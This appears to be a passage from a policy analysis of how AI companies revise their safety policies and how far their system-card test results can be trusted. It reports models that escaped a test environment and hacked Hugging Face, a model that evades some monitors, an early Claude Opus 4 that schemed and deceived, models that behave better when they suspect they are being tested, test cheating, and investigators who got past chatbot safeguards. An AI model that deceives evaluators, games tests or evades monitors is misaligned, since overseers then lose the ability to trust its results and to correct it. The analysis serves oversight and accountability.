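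SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. Its contents list ten coding benchmarks before any safety test. The card includes tests of honesty and sycophancy, but it no longer has a section on loss of control, and the contents show no sabotage audit. SpaceXAI does report how well the model automates the training and evaluation of new versions of itself, but it presents this as a selling point, whereas OpenAI tracks a closely related ability as a danger.

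Even where both cards cover the same danger, the newer one is harder to interpret. The Grok 4.5 card reports a score of 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, without Grok 4.20's score or a human baseline beside it. The earlier card gives those as 54% and 22%, so Grok 4.5's score looks like a substantial rise, if xAI ran the test the same way both times.

Companies other than xAI have also published thin reports, and the practice is not new. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the safety information in Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager", and Nolan found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as brief. Thin safety reports could become more common if AI companies follow the pattern of sustainability reports. GPT-6 Astra, however, had a detailed card on the day it was released.

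A thin report still has some value because it puts the company on record, on a known date, about which tests it ran, and an incident or an outside test can later contradict it. It also helps a customer choosing a model in its first week more than a fuller report that isn't out yet. But the late Grok 4.20 card is more useful than the early Grok 4.5 one for judging how xAI handles risk, because in it xAI published results that made its own model look worse.

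## What companies did when their safety policies became costly to follow

A company that publishes a late or thin system card faces some criticism. Following a safety policy can be much harder, because the policy may require the company to delay a model, spend heavily on security or stop development. Companies can avoid these demands in several ways, which critics often treat as the same.

- It breaks the rule if it tests after four months while the three-month rule still stands.
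- It reads the rule narrowly if it runs a quick partial check and counts that as the test.
- It rewrites the rule openly if it publishes a new version with a six-month interval and keeps the old one online.
- It drops the rule silently if it stops testing and never mentions the promise again.

Of the four, only breaking the rule is a clear breach. But outsiders notice an open rewrite most easily, so a company that openly changes its rules can attract more criticism than one that quietly lets a promise lapse.

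### Anthropic's early lapses and a changed footnote

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed that version. Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it considered stronger, but didn't update the policy, as an ambiguous clause may have required.
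- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to provide the "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to flag a model while it was still well short of a dangerous level.

Anthropic judged that all four issues posed minimal risk. The three-day delay is trivial, but the weak tests matter more, because a model that underperforms in testing can appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. Outsiders would probably never have discovered most of these issues, so the review is good evidence of candour.

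Anthropic changed its practice to address the missing techniques and began tracking such gaps systematically. For the other three shortfalls, it changed the policy. It set the interval at six months, clarified the ambiguous clause, and acknowledged the problem with the buffer. One lesson Anthropic drew was that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies".

The next notable change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic amended a policy footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights had to stop. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 was the stricter set for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

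The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both highly skilled and under a government's control. The new one excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. It therefore also excluded a skilled engineer stealing the weights for personal gain and an ordinary employee being blackmailed by a foreign government.

Later that month Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. It called the footnote change "a minor revision", but the change made the standard narrower and so easier to meet, and the timing suggests that Anthropic might have failed the old one. The timing doesn't prove this, because a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time is also likely to notice requirements that it wrote too broadly, and skilled insiders are much harder to stop than outside criminals.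 Anthropic published a marked-up version showing the change, but critics had only days to object before the standard took effect.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Like most frontier safety policies, Anthropic's original policy tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. According to GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has a different structure.

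| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required once a model passes a capability level | Measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, plus separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | General commitment to pause removed |
| Future safety work | Later safety levels "largely undefined" | A public roadmap of goals that are "nonbinding but publicly-declared" |
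| Reporting | Key information about testing and releasing models | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

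Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but the US federal government had done little. Finally, Anthropic thought that the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

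Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Such a change would also have been harder for outsiders to spot, because the pause commitment would have stayed in the text but been unlikely to be triggered.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety comes under pressure to abandon them.

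Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account supports the critics' view that commercial pressure was strong, but it is also an argument for the rewrite, because the people deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't if crossing it leads to a ruinous pause.

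Anthropic had faced such a decision two weeks before the rewrite. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had the model's misalignment risks under control. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, so the requirement did not apply, but it said that ruling this out had become difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, a less demanding step that it had promised when it launched the previous model.

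The rewrite didn't break any rules, because the earlier versions of the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise them. Anthropic had also warned in those versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

It is too early to tell how much the new goals constrain Anthropic. By 2 April, just over five weeks after publishing its roadmap, it had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects on information security and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is easy to verify but doesn't show that security has improved, and Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones. On 2 April it also clarified that it was still free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. This adds no commitment, because every AI company has that freedom.

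### OpenAI's exception for rivals and its compute pledge

Before it needed an exception to its policy, OpenAI wrote one into its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lets the company adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can already get dangerous help from a rival's model.

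To use the exception, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that loosening its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The duty to announce any change is a real protection because it prevents OpenAI from loosening its safeguards silently. But the comparison with the rival sets a low minimum. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet that condition, which leaves OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk as the main limit. OpenAI didn't invoke the exception in its announcements about GPT-6 Astra, the model that made its policy most burdensome to follow. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also deals with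 rivals, in an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The 2025 framework also removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI formally tracks. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other measures. OpenAI changed its written policy openly, as it did with the exception for rivals.

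An older OpenAI promise is harder to classify. In July 2023 the company pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both team leaders had left, and said it was integrating the work across its research. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

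The pledge runs until 2027, and OpenAI could argue that alignment research elsewhere in the company counts towards it. Outsiders would need figures on how much computing power alignment research received to tell whether OpenAI broke the pledge, reinterpreted it or silently dropped it. As with the vanished climate targets, the lack of a reported outcome is a reason for suspicion.

### When a company says the rule doesn't apply

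xAI set itself an unusually clear limit in August 2025. According to Gallagher, its policy barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. Unless the policy contained an exception for coding models, this looks like a broken rule. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

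The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, depends much more on the wording of the Preparedness Framework. The model was rated High on cybersecurity, and the framework requires models with that rating to have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment.

OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact. The monitoring therefore couldn't prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which OpenAI explains why its protections are sufficient. OpenAI argued that its policy didn't require such protection for this model. It called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of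 actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own policy, which by then was also binding under California law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Four passages in the framework bear on the dispute:

| Passage | Reading it supports |
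|---|---|
| The list of safeguards for High cybersecurity includes misalignment safeguards and doesn't mention autonomy | High capability is enough |
| The description of the risk says a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Both are needed |
| The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Either |
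| "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the arguments a company can make in a report on misalignment safeguards | High capability is enough |

The entry on long-range autonomy is ambiguous. Taken literally, it covers every model rated High, including those rated High only for biology. But it appears in a list of responses to particular abilities, so it may cover only models that have long-range autonomy.

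The last passage is awkward for OpenAI. If a lack of autonomy exempted a model from the requirement, OpenAI would have little need to argue in the report that the model lacked autonomy. The company apparently expected to write such reports for models it considered incapable of acting alone.

The critics' reading fits the published text better, though OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it intended. OpenAI's best evidence is the description of the risk, which suggests why it wanted these safeguards, but a rule usually applies even when the reason for it is absent. A speed limit outside a school exists to protect children, and it still applies when no child is in sight. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said of the text that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

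OpenAI also had trouble showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgement of its own experts. According to the system card, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one outside test, but US government testers saw it make progress over tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

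OpenAI applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High on cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about both, either reading of the rule would have required the safeguards.

OpenAI could have written a misalignment report arguing that the model lacked autonomy, or amended the framework before the launch. Either would have been more convincing than explaining the framework's intended meaning in the model's own system card. Still, much of the case against OpenAI comes from that card, where the company disclosed the weak tests and inadequate monitoring.

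Even if OpenAI had accepted the critics' reading, its compliance might have been hard to judge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

In July 2026 the argument moved to the highest level of the framework. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A model is Critical on cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

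- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought at least one of the models had probably crossed the Critical threshold, including Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston. Johnston pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws.

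Johnston also saw room for dispute. The flaws used in the breach may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The breach also doesn't show that the models could defeat "many" critical systems. The condition about a new kind of attack fits better, because the models had turned a cybersecurity test into an attack on another company. But whether they met that condition depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the models' strategy was, and the framework defines neither term precisely.

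OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had given GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating. On 1 September, it called GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't involved in the breach, the first model it had designated Critical. This implies that it hadn't rated the unreleased model in the breach Critical either.

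The breach also weakened OpenAI's February defence, at least for newer models. Models that had reportedly worked on their own for days seemed to have the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

### The Astra pause

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had concluded the night before. It paused any internal activities that involved the model and didn't meet its new security controls, and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work, in which the model uses tools to carry out tasks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown in development as required by the Preparedness Framework.

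On 18 August, OpenAI gave further details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other workloads. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

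OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's policy affected its actions, though some delays are stronger evidence than others. The pause announced on 7 August followed directly from a finding under the framework. The two-week training pause is weaker evidence, because a company with no safety policy might also have paused after its models attacked another firm. In August OpenAI linked that pause to both Astra's capabilities and the Hugging Face breach, but in September it said only that the pause came after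 the breach and was meant to harden its training systems. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he wanted to prepare for similar advances elsewhere, and the company stressed that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI also continued some work on Astra under stricter controls, so the pauses were not a full halt. Whether this broke the framework depends on when the duty to halt began and what would end it. On 7 August OpenAI had established only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it believed it had sufficient safeguards. It can therefore argue that it acted earlier than the rule required.

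OpenAI decides what meets a Critical standard. In *Path to Astra*, it wrote that safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model to develop dangerous exploits, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are sensible, but neither has a measurable threshold. OpenAI supported its decision with test results, including one in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

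Under the framework, the argument that a model's safeguards are adequate should also hold up against any ability to undermine them that testers discover. This rule applies to Astra, which can evade some of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that it relies mainly on training the model to behave well, with monitoring as an additional layer. That may be a reasonable basis for release, but readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement that it satisfies the rule.

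OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the highest level, though it did not promise to. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached Critical, it was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI therefore had to work out what Critical required when it already had a model that might be at that level.

A safety policy depends on the people who apply it as well as on its text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

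A company that has paid for expensive safeguards may also want its rivals to pay for similar ones. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security during model development, although it had lobbied against the state's AI safety law the year before. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, said that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might still be needed (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

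### Can a promise constrain a company that can rewrite it?

Companies have strong reasons to revise these policies. Tests go out of date, and Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy when AI models were mostly chatbots. The objection is that a promise doesn't constrain a company that can change it whenever it likes.

The record doesn't support the objection as stated. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it had promised to, though with the narrower security standard. OpenAI delayed Astra. Both companies could have rewritten their policies instead.

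Revising a promise has a price, including bad publicity, unhappy staff and less trust from regulators. Call that price R, and the cost of following the promise C. A company that cares only about these costs keeps its promise when

C < R

and rewrites it when C is greater than R. Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, and kept the commitment. It thought that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible to achieve alone, which makes C enormous, and it replaced the commitment. For OpenAI, a few weeks' delay to Astra was apparently affordable.

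A revisable promise therefore has some force, but it is weakest when compliance is most burdensome. This is a serious problem for a safety policy, because the most dangerous models are likely to need the most demanding safeguards. Hermle and Leicht's prediction was too sweeping for the less demanding commitments, but it describes the end of Anthropic's pause commitment fairly well.

Companies could limit the problem by deciding in advance which version of their policy applies to each model. For example, the policy in force when a model's training begins could govern its release, and any later weakening would apply only to later models. This would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4, while still allowing the 2026 rewrite for future models. It would also sometimes hold a company to a mistaken rule, so it might need an exception for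 rules that an outside reviewer agrees are unworkable.

Making promises harder to revise creates another problem, as Karnofsky's account illustrates. A company that can't change a burdensome rule has more reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed the threshold, or that the rule doesn't cover that kind of model. Stricter promises would therefore work best if someone outside the company judged whether a model had crossed the threshold.

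## Whether the test results in system cards hold up

When a company decides that a model has stayed below a capability threshold, it relies mainly on tests it ran itself. Outsiders can seldom repeat these tests, because they would need the same version of the model, the same questions and often a copy without safeguards. The errors Anthropic has corrected in its recent cards are mostly small. In April 2026, a day after publishing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation from an older model that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Two days after publishing another card in June, Anthropic fixed several figures labeled with the wrong model name. It is much harder to tell whether accurate results support the company's conclusion.

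### From a test to a verdict

A company makes several decisions between picking a test and declaring a model safe enough to release, and any of them can make an accurate report misleading. The examples in this table are invented.

| Step | What the company decides | How an accurate report can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | Which abilities or behaviours to measure | The tests use written questions, but the danger lies in practical help over several days |
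| Effort | How hard to try to get the model's best performance | Testers give the model one attempt, and a determined user would give it a hundred |
| Score | How to turn the runs into a number | An average over easy and hard requests hides a poor result on the hard ones |
| Threshold | What result would count as dangerous | The company names no number beforehand, so it can call any score acceptable |
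| Judgement | How to weigh results that point different ways | The company dwells on the model's weaknesses and mentions its strengths in passing |

Outsiders can easily miss a lack of effort in testing. They know that Anthropic left basic techniques out of some early tests because Anthropic reported it. Thresholds and judgement are easier to see, but only if the company explains them.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a biology exercise from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it. But no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic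 found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold.

These figures could support either verdict. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. But he rejects Anthropic's verdict on one of its autonomy thresholds, citing METR's estimate that AI was making the company's AI research about 1.9 times as fast.

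A fixed numerical threshold has problems too, as Anthropic's inconclusive quick tests of biological knowledge showed. But a company could write down before testing which results would worry it, and explain afterwards if it changed its mind.

METR complained that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, which was also a criticism of judgement more than data. In 2025 researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. A company that follows it explains how each test relates to a threat, how it drew out the model's abilities, how people score on the same test and how it interpreted the results. The company could still reach a poor verdict, but outsiders would have a better chance of finding where it went wrong.

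### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

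If a model passes all n runs of a test and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in twenty.

A failure rate of 1% may be good enough for a model that a few hundred researchers use. If the public makes a million relevant requests a day, that rate means 10,000 failures a day. Testers would need about three million clean runs to support a claim that the model fails less than once in a million requests.

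A single user can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result. Attackers probably learn from each refusal, so their success rate on the first attempt could be lower.

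The bound also depends on the runs being independent and resembling real use. If testers wrote ten requests and reworded each one thirty times, they might have closer to ten independent runs than 300. Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. A reader who sees only "0 failures in 300" in a system card can't tell whether the runs were independent.

### What government testers got from four chatbots

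The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan an attack. Two gave information about attacks meant to kill many people, and two about attacks on the electricity grid. Every chatbot's safeguards triggered at some point, but the investigators got past them, and each test took less than 12 hours. The information wasn't new, but GAO found the chatbots could turn it into a viable plan much faster than a person could.

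GAO didn't disclose which chatbot gave which answers, so readers can't compare its results with any one company's system card. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, adds that GAO found mistakes in the plans and couldn't verify every step. All the companies pointed out that their products had changed since the spring. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined tester "can sometimes get harmful content" by lying about the purpose of a request, and said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail.

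OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO's investigators and found that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, more than 99% of the responses passed, yet GAO still obtained information that it judged usable. Both findings can be correct, because a few bad answers may be all a user needs, and answers that look acceptable individually can add up to a plan. A refusal rate per request can therefore be accurate but a poor indicator of whether users get the information they want.

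Four tests are a very small sample, but four successful attacks establish more than four refusals would have. If the tests were independent and equally hard, getting usable information in all four would rule out a success rate below about 47%, at 95% confidence. Four refusals would have been consistent with the investigators succeeding up to 53% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

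In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and started to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests of the model's behaviour looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback over the expert testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

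The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, as researchers call this kind of flattery, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also tested for other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

OpenAI also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause. The trial with users measured much the same thing, whether people liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people too much. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

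OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, and it had expected this update to be subtle. If it had published its test results anyway, they would have been accurate and reassuring. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so the original model's card described a version that had since changed.

The version that outsiders test can also differ from the one the company releases. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released the model in May 2025. The early version schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Apollo didn't test the final version, which Anthropic believed would have done better. This is plausible because companies fix faults during training, but readers had only Anthropic's account of how much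 had changed. In other cases, the final version may be more capable than the one outsiders tested, so their reassuring results may no longer apply.

Even tests on the right version can end too early. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment findings in the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes a 24-hour round of tests that Anthropic ran before letting staff use the model in tools where it could act on its own. About twelve assessments ran in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic said it planned to repeat and improve the process.

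### Models that suspect a test

Alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass without being safe in real use, and models increasingly recognise tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview suspected a test without writing this down. Anthropic's researchers found this by examining the model's internal activity, so people who read only its written reasoning would have missed it.

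The problem affects more than one company. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps to tempt a model into misbehaving. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

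Two figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 look very different:

- Anthropic reported 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this is the share of transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 96%. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, explains that in one pre-release test the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation.

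The figures are compatible because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and then dismiss the idea or carry on as before, which would count towards AISI's figure but not Anthropic's. Neither figure measures how much better the model behaved because of its suspicion. cheema complains that Anthropic's card contains almost no estimate of this effect, or even of its direction, so readers can't tell how far to discount the alignment results.

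In the worst case, readers would have to discount clean test results heavily. A model might sometimes misbehave in real use, but never in a test run in which it considers that it might be in a test. If it considers this in 96% of runs, only 12 of 300 clean runs could have exposed the misbehavior. The highest failure rate consistent with the clean result then rises from 1% to about 22%.

Some experiments support the assumption that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker describes removing passages about being in a test from a model's reasoning. The model then acted covertly more often, and inserting such passages into other reasoning made it do so less often. Neither change switched covert behaviour fully on or off, so suspicion was only part of the explanation.

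peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something simpler with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In an environment that tempted it to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

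Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across peralice's wider benchmark. That would look like a major improvement in a system card, but much of it may have come from the model recognising the traps. Fable 5.2 still exploited a flawed programming task from an ordinary benchmark, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Opus 5.5. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

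OpenAI's own study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. In contrast to the preceding evidence, all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose raised or lowered its performance, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

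Safety scores can therefore make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. Hsu and Arnesen studied fairly ordinary decisions, so their results don't rule out the worst case for a model that deliberately hides its behaviour. The results do make it hard to correct system card scores by a fixed amount, because the error seems to depend on how a model interprets the purpose of each test.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. After Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise during an AISI test in July 2026, AISI researchers recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend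 treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More good results on the same test wouldn't settle this, because we would expect them under either explanation.

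### Why companies publish results that count against them

The companies themselves supplied much of this evidence. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o and published the research by Hsu and Arnesen. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) also explains where each of the company's methods falls short. Anthropic measured its models' suspicion that they were being tested and published the figures, even though they weaken its safety case.

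How far this is evidence of sincerity depends on what the company could have hidden and how much the admission harmed it. By the time OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update, users already knew about the flattery. But they could not have learned from using the model that OpenAI had launched it despite its testers' doubts, so that admission is better evidence of candour. Still, OpenAI made it while trying to repair its reputation, as legitimacy theory would predict.

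Anthropic had less outside pressure to publish the 43% figure, which came out with the model's card. But it also risked little by publishing it, because few customers will read that part of a long technical document and Anthropic kept its estimate of the misalignment risk at "low". Anthropic would have risked more if it had included an estimate of how much worse the model might behave when it didn't suspect a test.

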